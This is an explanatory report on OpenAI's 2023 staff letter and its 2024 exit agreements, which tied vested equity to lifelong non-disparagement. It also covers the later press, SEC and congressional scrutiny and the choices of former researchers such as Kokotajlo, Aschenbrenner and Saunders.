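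Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher, was one of the very few who did not sign the letter, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. Thezvi's *OpenAI #8* recounts that he agreed the board should resign but objected that the letter did not call for an independent new board, and that he says there was pressure to sign. The letter did ask for two new "lead independent directors", but it also suggested names, so Aschenbrenner may have doubted how independent they would be. He says that before OpenAI dismissed him the following year, a company lawyer asked him what he had been doing during the crisis.

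Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Thezvi suggests that a large share of those who held out had left within about six months. Retaliation could explain this, but people who sided with the board, or at least against Altman, also had the most reason to leave by choice.

Self-interest could have produced the same rush to sign even if nobody was afraid. In *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter points out that staying became less attractive as the list grew. If 100 of the 770 employees left, the rest would still own units in a working company, but if 700 left, the remaining 70 would own units in a company with almost no staff. Another commenter observes that the employees with the most stock tended to be managers, so a few large holders may have pressed many small ones to sign. Neither commenter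 had inside knowledge, but they show why we cannot tell from the speed of signing whether money or social pressure drove it.

Investors also had money at stake. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported at the time that they were trying to bring Altman back while planning to buy the staff's units. Fortune's writer understood that a venture capital firm had helped to draft the letter. If that is true, people with a purely financial interest helped shape the demands that staff signed. But the claim rests on one journalist's understanding, and help with the drafting would not explain why 97% of the company agreed with the letter.

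### Were they saving the organisation?

Staff had a good answer to the charge that they acted for money. They worked at what they considered the world's leading AI laboratory, and its board appeared ready to let it fall apart. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Noam Brown, a researcher who signed the staff letter, defended it as a way to save the mission. The signatories accused the directors of undermining "our mission and company" and of telling executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". Someone who believed that OpenAI had to exist for AGI to go well would have found that remark alarming even if she held no equity.

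The staff's threat to move to Microsoft counts against the view that they acted for OpenAI's mission. Microsoft exists to make profits for its shareholders, and no nonprofit would have controlled the lab there, so it was a strange place to pursue that mission. Staff could reply that they expected the board to give in and never meant to go. A safety researcher might also have thought that she could do more good at the new leading lab than at an abandoned one.

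This reply makes the signatures weaker evidence of any motive. The signatories wrote only that they "may" resign, so the letter committed them to nothing, and signing carried very little risk once hundreds of colleagues had done it. Actual resignations would have been much better evidence of what people were willing to give up.

Schloetzer, a scholar of corporate governance, told Fortune (2023) that it might be time for staff to "pick one side or the other". Fortune described the sides as the original mission and, in Altman's words, "a lot of people getting rich". Most signatories probably saw no such choice, because rescuing the company protected both their units and, in their view, the mission. The motives are easier to tell apart in the few cases where they conflicted. Pachocki and the others who resigned on Friday put loyalty ahead of their unvested units, and Sutskever risked billions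 by voting against Altman. These people were senior, and some were already rich, so their choices are a poor guide to what a first-year engineer would have done.

### A board that could not keep its staff

McCauley described OpenAI as "structured to resist pressure from investors". Its staff could not vote the directors out either, but they could resign, and most of what made OpenAI valuable would have left with them. Microsoft already had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology, so staff who moved there could have continued much the same work.

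In November 2023, unvested units gave OpenAI staff no reason to stay. Such units usually help a company's board because staff lose them by leaving, but employees thought theirs might soon be worthless if they stayed, and Microsoft was preparing to replace the units if they left. Toner testified in 2026 that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us", according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. She said the offer made the threat to leave together much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

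Even without equity, employees could have followed a popular chief executive to a richer employer. But their units meant that they personally stood to lose whenever the board put the mission ahead of the company's value. OpenAI had said in its own documents that the board might have to do this. The directors' remark about destroying the company was an extreme version of terms that staff had accepted when they took their units, yet the signatories treated it as proof that the directors were unfit.

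The crisis also gave Microsoft influence over who controlled the nonprofit. Altman discussed candidates for the new board by text message with Nadella and Scott, who rejected some, one with a "strong strong no". Taylor testified that the outgoing directors formally appointed their successors. Nadella said he had mostly proposed general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

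On LessWrong, one commenter asked why the board had not waited a few weeks, until the sale to Thrive had closed. Another replied that the directors had a fragile majority, and that Altman could have moved to force Toner out if he had learned of their plan. Waiting would probably have made little difference to the staff's finances. After a $1 billion sale, they would still have held at least $24 billion of units, and nearly half the staff would have received no cash.

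## How did OpenAI tie vested equity to silence, and what did it change?

Until May 2024, OpenAI warned departing employees that they could lose their vested units unless they signed exit papers that barred them for life from criticising the company. It withdrew the threat within a week of the first press report about it, and says it never cancelled anyone's vested units. But it kept control over who could sell units and when. It also kept in force an unknown number of agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

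### The release staff had agreed to

Anyone who accepted units agreed to sign a release of legal claims on leaving. This requirement appeared in the employee's grant agreement and in section 7.5(c) of the operating agreement of Aestas, LLC, one of the two holding companies for staff units. A departing employee had 60 days to sign "a general release of claims". Otherwise, all their units, including vested ones, fell to zero as of the day they left, and they had to repay any distributions received since then. If an employee died, the estate had to sign.

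This release was fairly narrow. It covered only claims against Aestas and its other members, on matters relating to Aestas, up to the day the employee left. Section 7.5(c) does not mention criticism or secrecy. An employee who read it would have expected to give up the right to sue over past events, which employers often ask of departing employees, usually in return for severance pay.

The release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", and OpenAI could argue that this phrase let it add its own terms. But a promise about what someone will say in the future is hard to describe as a release of claims.

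### The release they received

The General Release that OpenAI gave leavers in 2024 was a much broader contract:

| | Release described in the Aestas agreement | Release offered in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sign | 60 days | 7 days |
| Claims given up | Claims about Aestas | Nearly all claims against OpenAI, its staff, directors, investors and affiliates |
| Secrecy | None | The terms stay secret for life |
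| Criticism | No restriction | No disparaging statements, with no end date |
| Penalty for a later breach | None | Damages, legal costs and recovery of the equity |

In return for all this, the employee got only what paragraph 1 offered, which was to keep the units she had already vested.

Under the non-disparagement clause in Paragraph 14, departing employees promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to anyone in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause had no exception for true statements. If a former safety researcher had published an accurate article arguing that OpenAI had rushed the tests of a new model, OpenAI could have called it a breach, even ten years after she left. The clause also protected the company's officers, directors and equity holders, so she could have broken it by criticising Altman or a large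 investor.

Under paragraph 11, a breach would have entitled OpenAI to recover "any equity interests" she had kept under the release, on top of damages and legal fees. Any dispute would have gone to a private arbitrator in San Francisco, and the loser would normally have had to pay the winner's lawyers. Even after signing, she could therefore have lost her units by criticizing OpenAI.

Paragraph 10 made the arrangement hard to discover. Departing employees could describe the terms only to their lawyers, tax advisers, accountants and immediate family, and they were liable if any of those people talked. People still working at OpenAI could not easily learn from former colleagues what they would have to sign when they left, and outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent by choice.

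The contract may have been legally weak because US law normally requires each side to give the other something of value, and OpenAI was offering people property they had already earned. OpenAI could reply that the units had always depended on a release, so letting someone keep them was a real benefit. That is a reasonable defence of the waiver of claims, but a much weaker one of the secrecy and non-disparagement terms, which the Aestas agreement had not mentioned. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

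### Removal and forced purchase

OpenAI had other powers over vested units that did not depend on the release. Under section 7.3(b)(2) of the Aestas agreement, the company could remove a member if it decided in good faith that her continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests or those of its affiliates, or if it had "Cause". Section 7.5(d) then allowed it to reduce her units to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". It could backdate the cancellation to the date of the conduct that led to her removal and demand the return of any distributions paid after that date.

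Section 7.5(d) did not allow cancellation of vested equity solely because a person's employment had ended, which was a separate ground for removal. The news site Vox, which published the documents, therefore slightly overstated this power when it said OpenAI could wipe out the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. But a public accusation could easily count as "materially adverse", so the distinction would have given a critic little protection.

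It is less clear whether OpenAI could use this power against people who had already left, because section 7.3(b) applied to members, and people who left became assignees, who kept only economic rights. Section 7.8(g) let the company force assignees to sell at "Fair Market Value", which made holders fear a price of $0.

Even a buyout at the full market price could have cost a former employee millions of dollars in later growth. If OpenAI had bought out someone with 10,000 units in December 2024 at the $210 that SoftBank was paying, she would have received $2.1 million. By early 2026 the same holding was worth about $6.9 million, or $4.8 million more, assuming each unit became one share.

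### Why exclusion could work like a clawback

One former employee refused to sign the first papers he received and hired a lawyer. According to Vox, OpenAI responded with new papers that dropped the threat that he could lose his units. Instead, anyone who refused to sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other sale OpenAI arranged.

Excluding a former employee from the sales that OpenAI controlled could be nearly as effective as cancelling her units, because in 2024 those sales were the only realistic way to sell them. She would still own units that might be worth millions of dollars, but she could not spend that money.

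Exclusion was less severe than cancellation for someone who didn't need the money soon. A person excluded in 2024 would have missed three large sales, in December 2024, October 2025 and August 2026, but she might be able to sell after a stock market listing, probably at a much higher price than in 2024. Nobody could count on that in 2024, though. A former employee who needed money for a house, or who thought OpenAI might fail, had good reason to treat the two threats as almost the same. OpenAI could also have forced her to sell at any time while she waited.

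OpenAI could also make this threat without contradicting its public assurances. As Vox pointed out, the company could exclude someone from every sale and still truthfully say it had not taken back her equity.

### What Vox reported in May 2024

Vox reporter Kelsey Piper (2024) revealed the exit agreement on 17 May 2024 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. Three days earlier, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's team on controlling very advanced AI, had announced that they were leaving. Piper reported that departing employees who refused to sign the agreement, or who later broke it, could lose all their vested equity. She noted that confidentiality agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but that it is unusual for them to put vested equity at risk. She cited Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher who said he had given up what would probably have been a fortune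 rather than sign.

Her second investigation, on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents and showed how OpenAI had pressed people to sign. In two cases Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to study them, and OpenAI replied that it required a signature within the seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative warned that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity" and said the company was "just doing things by the book".

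The Aestas agreement gave departing employees 60 days to deliver a release, so it was OpenAI that added the one-week deadline. Under paragraph 24, the release became void if the employee had not signed it within a week. The employee then had up to 53 days to deliver another release that OpenAI would accept, but could no longer use the company's version. Few people could have found a suitable lawyer and made a decision worth millions of dollars in that first week. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

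Vox found that most departing employees signed, though nobody has published a count. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post that tracks which former employees are free to speak, also says most probably signed. The post dates the lifelong promises to 2017 at the latest, while OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the equity provision had existed since 2019. Both dates may be right, since OpenAI had no equity units to threaten to take away until it created its for-profit company in 2019.

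### OpenAI's defence and Altman's signature

OpenAI first told Piper that it had "never canceled any current or former employee's vested equity" and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told her this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

The claim that OpenAI had never cancelled vested units may well be true. OpenAI later added that it had not taken units away "even when people didn't sign the departure documents", which implies that some people had refused and kept their holdings. Under section 7.5(c), their units should have fallen to zero automatically after 60 days, so OpenAI must have chosen not to apply its own rule. But the absence of cancellations is weak evidence of how much pressure leavers felt, because a threat that persuades most people to sign rarely has to be carried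 out, and leavers did not know that OpenAI would let them keep their units.

On 18 May Altman apologised on X. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop," he wrote. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision on cancelling equity, which he called one of the few things that had genuinely embarrassed him at OpenAI. He wrote that he had not known this was happening and should have. He invited former employees worried about an old agreement to contact him.

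Piper wrote in the second investigation that the company's own documents were hard to reconcile with Altman's statement. All three signatures on the last public page of the April 2023 Aestas agreement are his. Vox asked OpenAI whether his signature contradicted his statement, and OpenAI did not answer.

Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew about the clause. The agreement runs to more than 50 dense pages, and chief executives often rely on lawyers to read such documents. The evidence against Kwon is stronger. As general counsel, he signed the short separation letter in which OpenAI plainly told the employee that she had to sign a release within 60 days to keep her units. Lightcap's name is on the release itself, as chief operating officer. Kwon told staff that his team had noticed the problem about a month before Vox's report, and that "the fact that it went this long before the catch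 is on me". It is hard to believe that none of OpenAI's leaders understood the policy, though Altman might not have.

### What OpenAI withdrew and what it kept

OpenAI went much further on 22 and 23 May, and made more concessions in June:

| Power over leavers | What OpenAI promised in 2024 | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling vested units | In May, never to do it, whether or not someone had signed | The removal clause, unless OpenAI has since deleted it |
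| Enforcing silence | In May, to release former staff and drop the clause from standard papers | Mutual non-disparagement agreements |
| Forcing a sale at fair market value | In June, not to enforce the clause and to rewrite it | Nothing known |
| Controlling sales | In June, to give current and former staff the same limits | Discretion over who may take part, and priority for current staff when demand falls short |
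| Keeping exit terms secret | Nothing specific | Possibly paragraph 10 |

OpenAI told each former employee in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", CNBC (2024) reported. The company also promised not to enforce clauses against soliciting its staff or customers. A spokesperson said OpenAI was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". The promise not to cancel units was broad enough to cover both the release and the removal clause, although OpenAI did not mention the latter.

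It was unclear at first how many people OpenAI had released from their promises not to criticise it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that it had released "a majority" of past employees. *OpenAI Fallout*, a LessWrong post, raised the possibility that well-known safety researchers had never received the memo releasing them, and pointed out that anyone still under contract would not have been free to complain. This suspicion was reasonable in May but became weaker in July, when OpenAI told senators that it had voided the provisions for all current and former employees and had written to them a second time. Bloomberg's "majority" may reflect the exception for mutual agreements.

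In a mutual non-disparagement agreement, the company and the employee each promise not to criticise the other. People usually negotiate such terms individually, for example when they settle a dispute or leave a senior post. In the 2024 General Release, only the employee made the promise. OpenAI had some reason to treat mutual agreements differently, because releasing the other person would have left OpenAI bound by its own promise. But it could have offered to cancel both promises. It has not published the number of mutual agreements, and anyone who signed one may also have promised to keep it secret.

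Some former employees wanted firmer commitments about share sales. In late May, one of them wrote to OpenAI that he and others needed more answers before they could "feel safe from retaliation against us via our vested equity", according to CNBC. He asked whether the company would exclude anyone from tender offers under any circumstances, and had not received a reply when CNBC published its report in June. An employee who resigned that month told colleagues that management's explanations had left his trust "completely broken".

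The June changes that Newsio reported addressed much of this concern, but OpenAI did not rule out excluding individuals. It later told current and former employees with eligible shares that they could join its donation rounds, according to Feedbagel's *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change*.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

One or more anonymous whistleblowers took the exit papers and other agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In a letter of 1 July 2024 to its chair, they asked the agency to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally stopped staff from raising concerns, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. SEC Rule 21F-17(a) forbids obstructing anyone from reporting possible violations of securities law to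 the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

The letter made four allegations, which Warren and Trahan (2024) quote in a letter of their own to Altman. They can be compared with the 2024 release, although the complaint also covered other agreements:

- **OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC.** Paragraph 14 had none, but paragraph 5 allowed leavers to give information to any state or federal agency.
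- **Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.** Paragraph 12 required written consent for any disclosure, though paragraph 5 probably overrode it in an official investigation.
- **The agreements were themselves secret.** This was true of the release, with exceptions for disclosures that the law required or protected.
- **Staff had to give up rewards that Congress intended for whistleblowers.** Leavers waived any money from claims that an agency pursued on their behalf. It is debatable whether this included the SEC's own rewards, because another paragraph mentioned only money "from OpenAI".

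On this evidence, the complaint was plausible but not certain to succeed against the 2024 release. A departing employee with seven days to decide might easily have missed the exception in paragraph 5, though a lawyer could find it. The SEC's rule is meant to keep such employees from being afraid to report.

OpenAI's reforms in May would not have protected it from a penalty. In 2015, in its first case of this kind, the SEC sanctioned the engineering company KBR even though KBR had agreed to correct its wording and contact former staff. A fine would probably have mattered less to OpenAI than the publicity. J.P. Morgan paid $18 million in January 2024 for breaking the same rule, less than the $30 million of stock that a single OpenAI employee could sell in October 2025. The SEC has not announced any action against OpenAI over the agreements.

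### Questions from Congress

Five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024 to ask OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). They also asked it to remove any other terms it could use to punish critics, "such as the ability to prevent employees from selling their equity" in tender offers, or explain why it would not.

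In his reply on 31 July, Kwon promised not to enforce non-disparagement agreements except mutual ones, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). On tender offers, he wrote only that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so. That did not answer the senators, who had asked about people who keep their equity but cannot sell it. The omission is puzzling because OpenAI had already promised holders equal access to sales in June. OpenAI may have wanted to keep some discretion, or Kwon may have reused a prepared statement.

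Two more letters followed in August. Senator Grassley (2024), an Iowa Republican, asked for the revised agreements and how many times since 2023 employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, asked for copies of everything OpenAI had sent staff in May and July. The new employee handbook allowed reports to any government agency, but a handbook does not normally cancel a signed agreement, so they also asked which would prevail if the handbook conflicted with an employee's contract.

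Neither Grassley's letter nor the one from Warren and Trahan appears to have led to a public reply, and OpenAI still hasn't published the revised agreements. The senators' first letter did get OpenAI to put its promise on non-disparagement in writing to Congress. Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, considered the senators' requests "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect of the old agreements, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. Former staff had learned that OpenAI could write such terms and keep them secret for five years, so a promise not to use them might not make people confident enough to speak.

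### Did the powers survive the move to stock?

No stock agreement for OpenAI's staff is public, so it is unknown whether the stock that replaced the units in October 2025 carries any of these powers. OpenAI says all holders now own "the same type of traditional stock". That means everyone's shares earn the same return, but it does not show what employees had to sign to receive them.

The change of legal form probably helps staff. Delaware, where OpenAI set up Aestas, lets members of a limited liability company agree to almost any terms, including canceling their own holdings. A corporation has less freedom to cancel shares it has already issued, but it can still restrict sales by contract, reserve a right to buy shares back, and attach conditions to restricted stock units that have not yet turned into shares.

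OpenAI almost certainly still has the power to approve share sales, since it reportedly cracked down on unauthorised ones in 2026. With that power, it could still exclude a critic from sales, although there is no public evidence that it has excluded anyone since 2024. A stock market listing would remove this power once the lock-up ended. It should also make the current terms easier to check, because companies that go public in the US must file their main stock plans and usually file their standard award agreements too.

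OpenAI can also dismiss employees, who then normally lose their unvested stock. In October 2026 it defended its dismissal of several safety researchers over an alleged "breach of trust". The researchers said colleagues working on safety would now be afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). Nolan took the dismissals as a sign that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents (*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, 2026). An employee with several million dollars of unvested stock has a strong reason to avoid dismissal, even if OpenAI never takes back her vested stock.

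## Why did some critics act against their own financial interest?

The few critics who risked their OpenAI equity mostly say they wanted to stay free to speak about a company they no longer trusted. That fits what they did fairly well, because they chose before they knew what it would cost them. It cost them less than people often assume. Daniel Kokotajlo, the best known of them, kept his vested units, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is the only named person who seems to have gone without equity because he would not sign.

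### Kokotajlo's $1.7 million

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, and his job included forecasting AI progress. He had once thought AGI might arrive around 2050. By 2024 he saw a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2027, and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. He told the New York Times, in a story that NZ Herald reprinted, that in 2023 he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety". He said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, writing to his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly".

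OpenAI then asked him to sign exit papers that would ban him for life from criticizing the company. He understood from the papers and his exchanges with the company that he would lose his vested units after 60 days if he refused. He and his wife "thought hard about it", he wrote that June, and decided that his freedom to speak mattered more. He told OpenAI that he could not sign because he did not think the policy was ethical.

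He valued the vested units at roughly $1.7 million, while TIME put them at about $2 million. In an online discussion that spring, he had written that they were probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both of his figures are right, the rest of the family's net worth was at most about $300,000.

His resignation had already cost him his unvested units, which OpenAI did not promise to protect. On the standard schedule, between 33% and 56% of his first grant would have vested by April 2024, depending on when in 2022 he joined. If the $1.7 million came from that grant, the unvested part was worth between $1.3 million and $3.4 million. He never lost the $1.7 million he is known for risking, and it may have been worth less than the unvested units he did lose.

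OpenAI withdrew its threat in late May, before Kokotajlo's 60 days had run out, and he confirmed that month that he still had his vested units. For several weeks, though, he had good reason to believe he had given up most of what his family owned.

### The same units in 2026

Kokotajlo presumably valued his units at the latest price available when he left. That price came from the staff sale led by Thrive, in which buyers valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Heeter and Clark, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. The unit price in that sale is not public, but later prices allow an estimate:

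- SoftBank paid $210 a unit in December 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion, as Fortune reported, so a unit was worth about $115 at $86 billion;
- at $115 each, $1.7 million was about 14,800 units;
- investors paid $687.69 a share in March 2026, according to OraCore's *OpenAI’s private valuation hits $908.81B*, and CTech reported roughly the same valuation for OpenAI's purchase from staff in August;
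- at that price, 14,800 shares were worth about $10.2 million.

This assumes that each unit became one share. OpenAI's valuation rose almost tenfold between the two sales, so the holding would have reached $16.8 million without dilution. If TIME's starting figure of $2 million is more accurate, the holding would be worth about $12 million after dilution.

The holding would be worth more at more recent prices, but those are less reliable. Forge's price of $954.70 on 13 October 2026 would make the units worth about $14.1 million, but Forge calculates that figure for a company with no public share price, so it is not what a particular buyer paid. OpenAI's target valuation of $1.25 trillion would imply slightly more, but EconoTimes reported on 1 December that the company had not yet completed the fundraising. It is not publicly known whether Kokotajlo still holds the units.

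A similar choice later on would have cost many employees far more than the sixfold increase in price suggests, because more of their equity had also vested. For the employee who received $2 million of units in early 2023, just under 30% had vested by April 2024, worth about $1.7 million at the $86 billion valuation, which matches Kokotajlo's figure. By August 2026, seven-eighths had vested, worth about $31 million. If OpenAI had kept its old policy, she would have had 18 times as much to lose by refusing to sign.

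### Aschenbrenner's refusal

In 2023, Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's new "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He told the podcast host Patel that he was just short of one year at the company, when his equity would have started to vest. OpenAI still offered him equity worth "close to a million dollars" if he signed its exit papers. He turned it down, saying "freedom is priceless".

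Aschenbrenner had no vested units that OpenAI could threaten to take away. In effect, the company was offering him severance pay in return for a signature. He called it "pretty rough" to make people sign in order to keep vested equity, but said a severance agreement might be different.

OpenAI's promise in May covered only vested units, so it did not help him. There is no public sign that the company renewed its offer. Under the same assumptions as before, the equity he declined would have been worth just under $6 million by August 2026.

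His account of the dismissal is one-sided, as any such account would be. OpenAI told employees it had fired him for leaking. He says the leak was a document of ideas on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing a sensitive detail, and that such sharing was normal at the time. He had earlier received a warning after sending the board a memo about weak security, and he says the company told him that warning was why it fired him instead of warning him again. If OpenAI's version is right, he may have refused partly out of anger, but he still had to decide whether being able to speak was worth a million dollars.

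### Saunders signed first and spoke later

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 after three years there. He told TIME that he signed the non-disparagement agreement to keep the right to sell his equity. When people online asked that spring why he had left and whether he had signed anything, he answered "no comment".

By early June he was giving interviews. He told TIME that by doing so he "might never be able to access vested equity worth millions of dollars", but that a public debate about AGI companies was more important. OpenAI had already told him that it did "not intend to enforce" his agreement, but this fell short of releasing him from it, and the company still controlled share sales. His fear was reasonable, though his risk was much smaller than Kokotajlo's had been in April.

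In September 2024, William Saunders told a Senate subcommittee that he had resigned because he "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions about AGI by itself (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*). There is no public evidence that OpenAI took his units or kept him out of a sale.

The agreement is the obvious explanation for his silence in the spring. He had already resigned when he declined to comment, so his silence is hard to attribute to a change of heart. His case suggests that someone can care a great deal about the dangers of AI and still sign to protect millions of dollars, then speak once they are less likely to lose the money.

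### Others with a known position

Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, signed the release, but in 2023 she sold all her OpenAI equity to avoid a real or apparent conflict of interest. She says it never occurred to her that OpenAI could take the equity back or stop her selling it, and that money did not influence what she said about the company. She sold before the large rise in price. If she sold at the early 2023 valuation of $29 billion, for example, each $1 million of equity would have grown to about $17.6 million by August 2026, assuming the 40% dilution used earlier. Selling equity to reduce a conflict of interest can therefore cost a critic more than many of the threats in an exit agreement.

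Jan Leike, who co-led the superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and then wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He did so days before OpenAI promised all former staff that they would keep their vested units. The size of his holding and the terms of his departure are not public, so it is unclear how much he risked.

Jacob Hilton, another former researcher, publicly criticised OpenAI in June 2024, after it had withdrawn the threat to vested equity. He credited the company for the change but argued that people who disclosed a broken safety commitment could still fear losing their jobs or being sued. The value of his holding is not public either.

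Kokotajlo may not have been the first to resist. Zvi (2024) wrote in *OpenAI* that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed, but Aschenbrenner left around the same time, and OpenAI's statements imply that there were others. One may be an unnamed former employee who hired a lawyer, though it is not known whether he eventually signed. He called the company's methods a "legal retaliation toolbox", according to the Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

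### Three different risks

News reports often describe these people as giving up equity to speak out, but they took different risks:

| Action | What the person risked | Who did it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sign the exit papers | Vested units | Kokotajlo | He kept them |
| Criticising OpenAI while holding vested units | The units or, after May 2024, mainly the chance to sell them | Kokotajlo, Saunders | No known loss |
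| Leaving before units vested | All unvested units | Everyone who left with unvested units | A certain loss |

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner before his units vested, so he lost them. The company offered to return some if he signed, but he refused, which made the loss permanent.

Leaving before units vest is weak evidence of principle, because people give up unvested units whatever their reason for resigning, and a competitor may well make up the loss. Criticising OpenAI while holding its equity is better evidence, though its strength depends on when the person spoke. Before late May 2024, critics faced an explicit written threat to their equity. Afterward, they had to weigh the chance that OpenAI would break its public promise not to take it.

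Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is the clearest case because he could have avoided the loss by signing. He was already leaving and, as far as is known, had no new employer to compensate him. He stood to gain only the right to criticise OpenAI.

### The reasons they gave

Kokotajlo wrote that he refused because he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company in the future, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say and was "a bit scared of media attention". Refusing left him free to speak if he later saw something that the public needed to know.

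If he had signed and later spoken out because the need became urgent, he could have faced damages and legal costs as well as the loss of his units. Refusing to sign limited the possible loss to the units, though he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, gave a reason to doubt that this freedom was worth so much. He wrote in June 2024 that people at the leading AI companies had long been free to discuss the dangers of AGI in public, with their leaders' support, as long as they didn't reveal confidential information. This was largely true of general warnings about AI, but the exit papers banned criticism of OpenAI itself, and Kokotajlo's main concern was how OpenAI would behave.

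All three men's accounts show distrust of the company's leaders. Kokotajlo thought Altman had agreed with him and then done nothing. Saunders told TIME that Altman was "very uncomfortable with oversight and accountability". Aschenbrenner complained that OpenAI had not kept its public commitments, especially a promise it had used to recruit people, to give long-term safety research 20% of its computing power.

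Aschenbrenner had worked for a grant-making group backed by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX, and lost his job overnight when FTX collapsed. He told Patel that he and others had tended to excuse chief executives' behaviour because they were successful, and that he now thought it worth paying close attention to the character of the people one works for. He did not compare Altman to Bankman-Fried, but the experience may have made him less willing to sign away his right to speak.

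The size of the danger could justify the sacrifice even if speaking was unlikely to help. Suppose a researcher thinks that AI may well cause human extinction and that speaking freely can reduce the chance by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives on average. Someone who accepts these numbers and puts other people's lives ahead of his own wealth should give up $1.7 million without much hesitation.

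However, this argument would justify almost any sacrifice by anyone with similar beliefs, and Saunders signed even though he also worried about catastrophic risks. People who shared those fears could also reasonably doubt that their criticism would change anything, or think they could do more good by donating the money. One reader asked Kokotajlo's online audience to compare his freedom to speak with what he might have achieved by giving the $1.7 million away. Kokotajlo himself wrote that he did not know whether the sacrifice was worth it. Belief in a large risk probably made the loss seem worth considering, and distrust of OpenAI then made silence seem dangerous.

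### What made the choice easier

Kokotajlo had some financial security even without the units. He told readers that his family was "doing fine." Experienced AI researchers can usually find well-paid work, so they can replace savings more easily than someone near retirement. Still, he was risking at least 85% of his family's wealth, which few people would do just because they could earn more later.

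Saunders may have been more financially secure. He joined in 2021, early enough to have sold units in the 2023 and early 2024 sales if OpenAI's rules allowed it, though he has not said whether he did. An employee who has already sold a few million dollars of units can live well without the rest, so criticizing the company is less of a financial risk for them than for someone who has yet to sell any.

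Support from peers was important, but much of it came after the critics had made their decisions. When Kokotajlo's refusal became known, people concerned about AI safety praised it as a public service and discussed raising money to repay part of his loss. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented him and ten other OpenAI employees without charge. Nobody appears to have promised him money or legal help when he refused in April, though he may have expected sympathy from people he knew.

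People often suggest that believers in AGI find it easy to give up money because they expect it to matter less in future. Kokotajlo has not given this reason in any of his published explanations, but his forecasts make it plausible. If he thought there was an even chance of AGI within three years and a high risk of disaster afterward, savings for old age would have looked less useful.

The same belief can also make equity more attractive. If machines take over most paid work, wage earners lose their income, while the machines' owners may become extremely rich. Saunders told TIME that he had joined OpenAI hoping it would grapple with how much power people would have once a machine could do their work. Someone with that worry has a selfish reason to keep shares in an AI company. Aschenbrenner, who also expected AGI soon, went on to start a hedge fund.

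By late 2025, Kokotajlo had moved his median estimate for AGI into the 2030s. If he had been counting on money losing its importance by about 2027, he would have underestimated the value of what he was prepared to give up.

### Did they lose anything?

OpenAI did not take Kokotajlo's fortune, although his is the most famous case of a critic's sacrifice. He kept units that may now be worth about $10 million, and he gained from the conversion like other holders. Saunders apparently lost nothing by speaking out either.

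Kokotajlo kept his units, but this is a poor guide to his motives because he did not know in April 2024 that OpenAI would let him keep them. The company changed course under pressure from press coverage that included his own case.

He might have guessed that the threat was legally weak, or that OpenAI would back down to avoid embarrassment. Even if he put the chance of keeping everything at 40%, his expected loss was about $1 million, or half of the family's wealth. And if he did keep everything, OpenAI might still have shut him out of its share sales.

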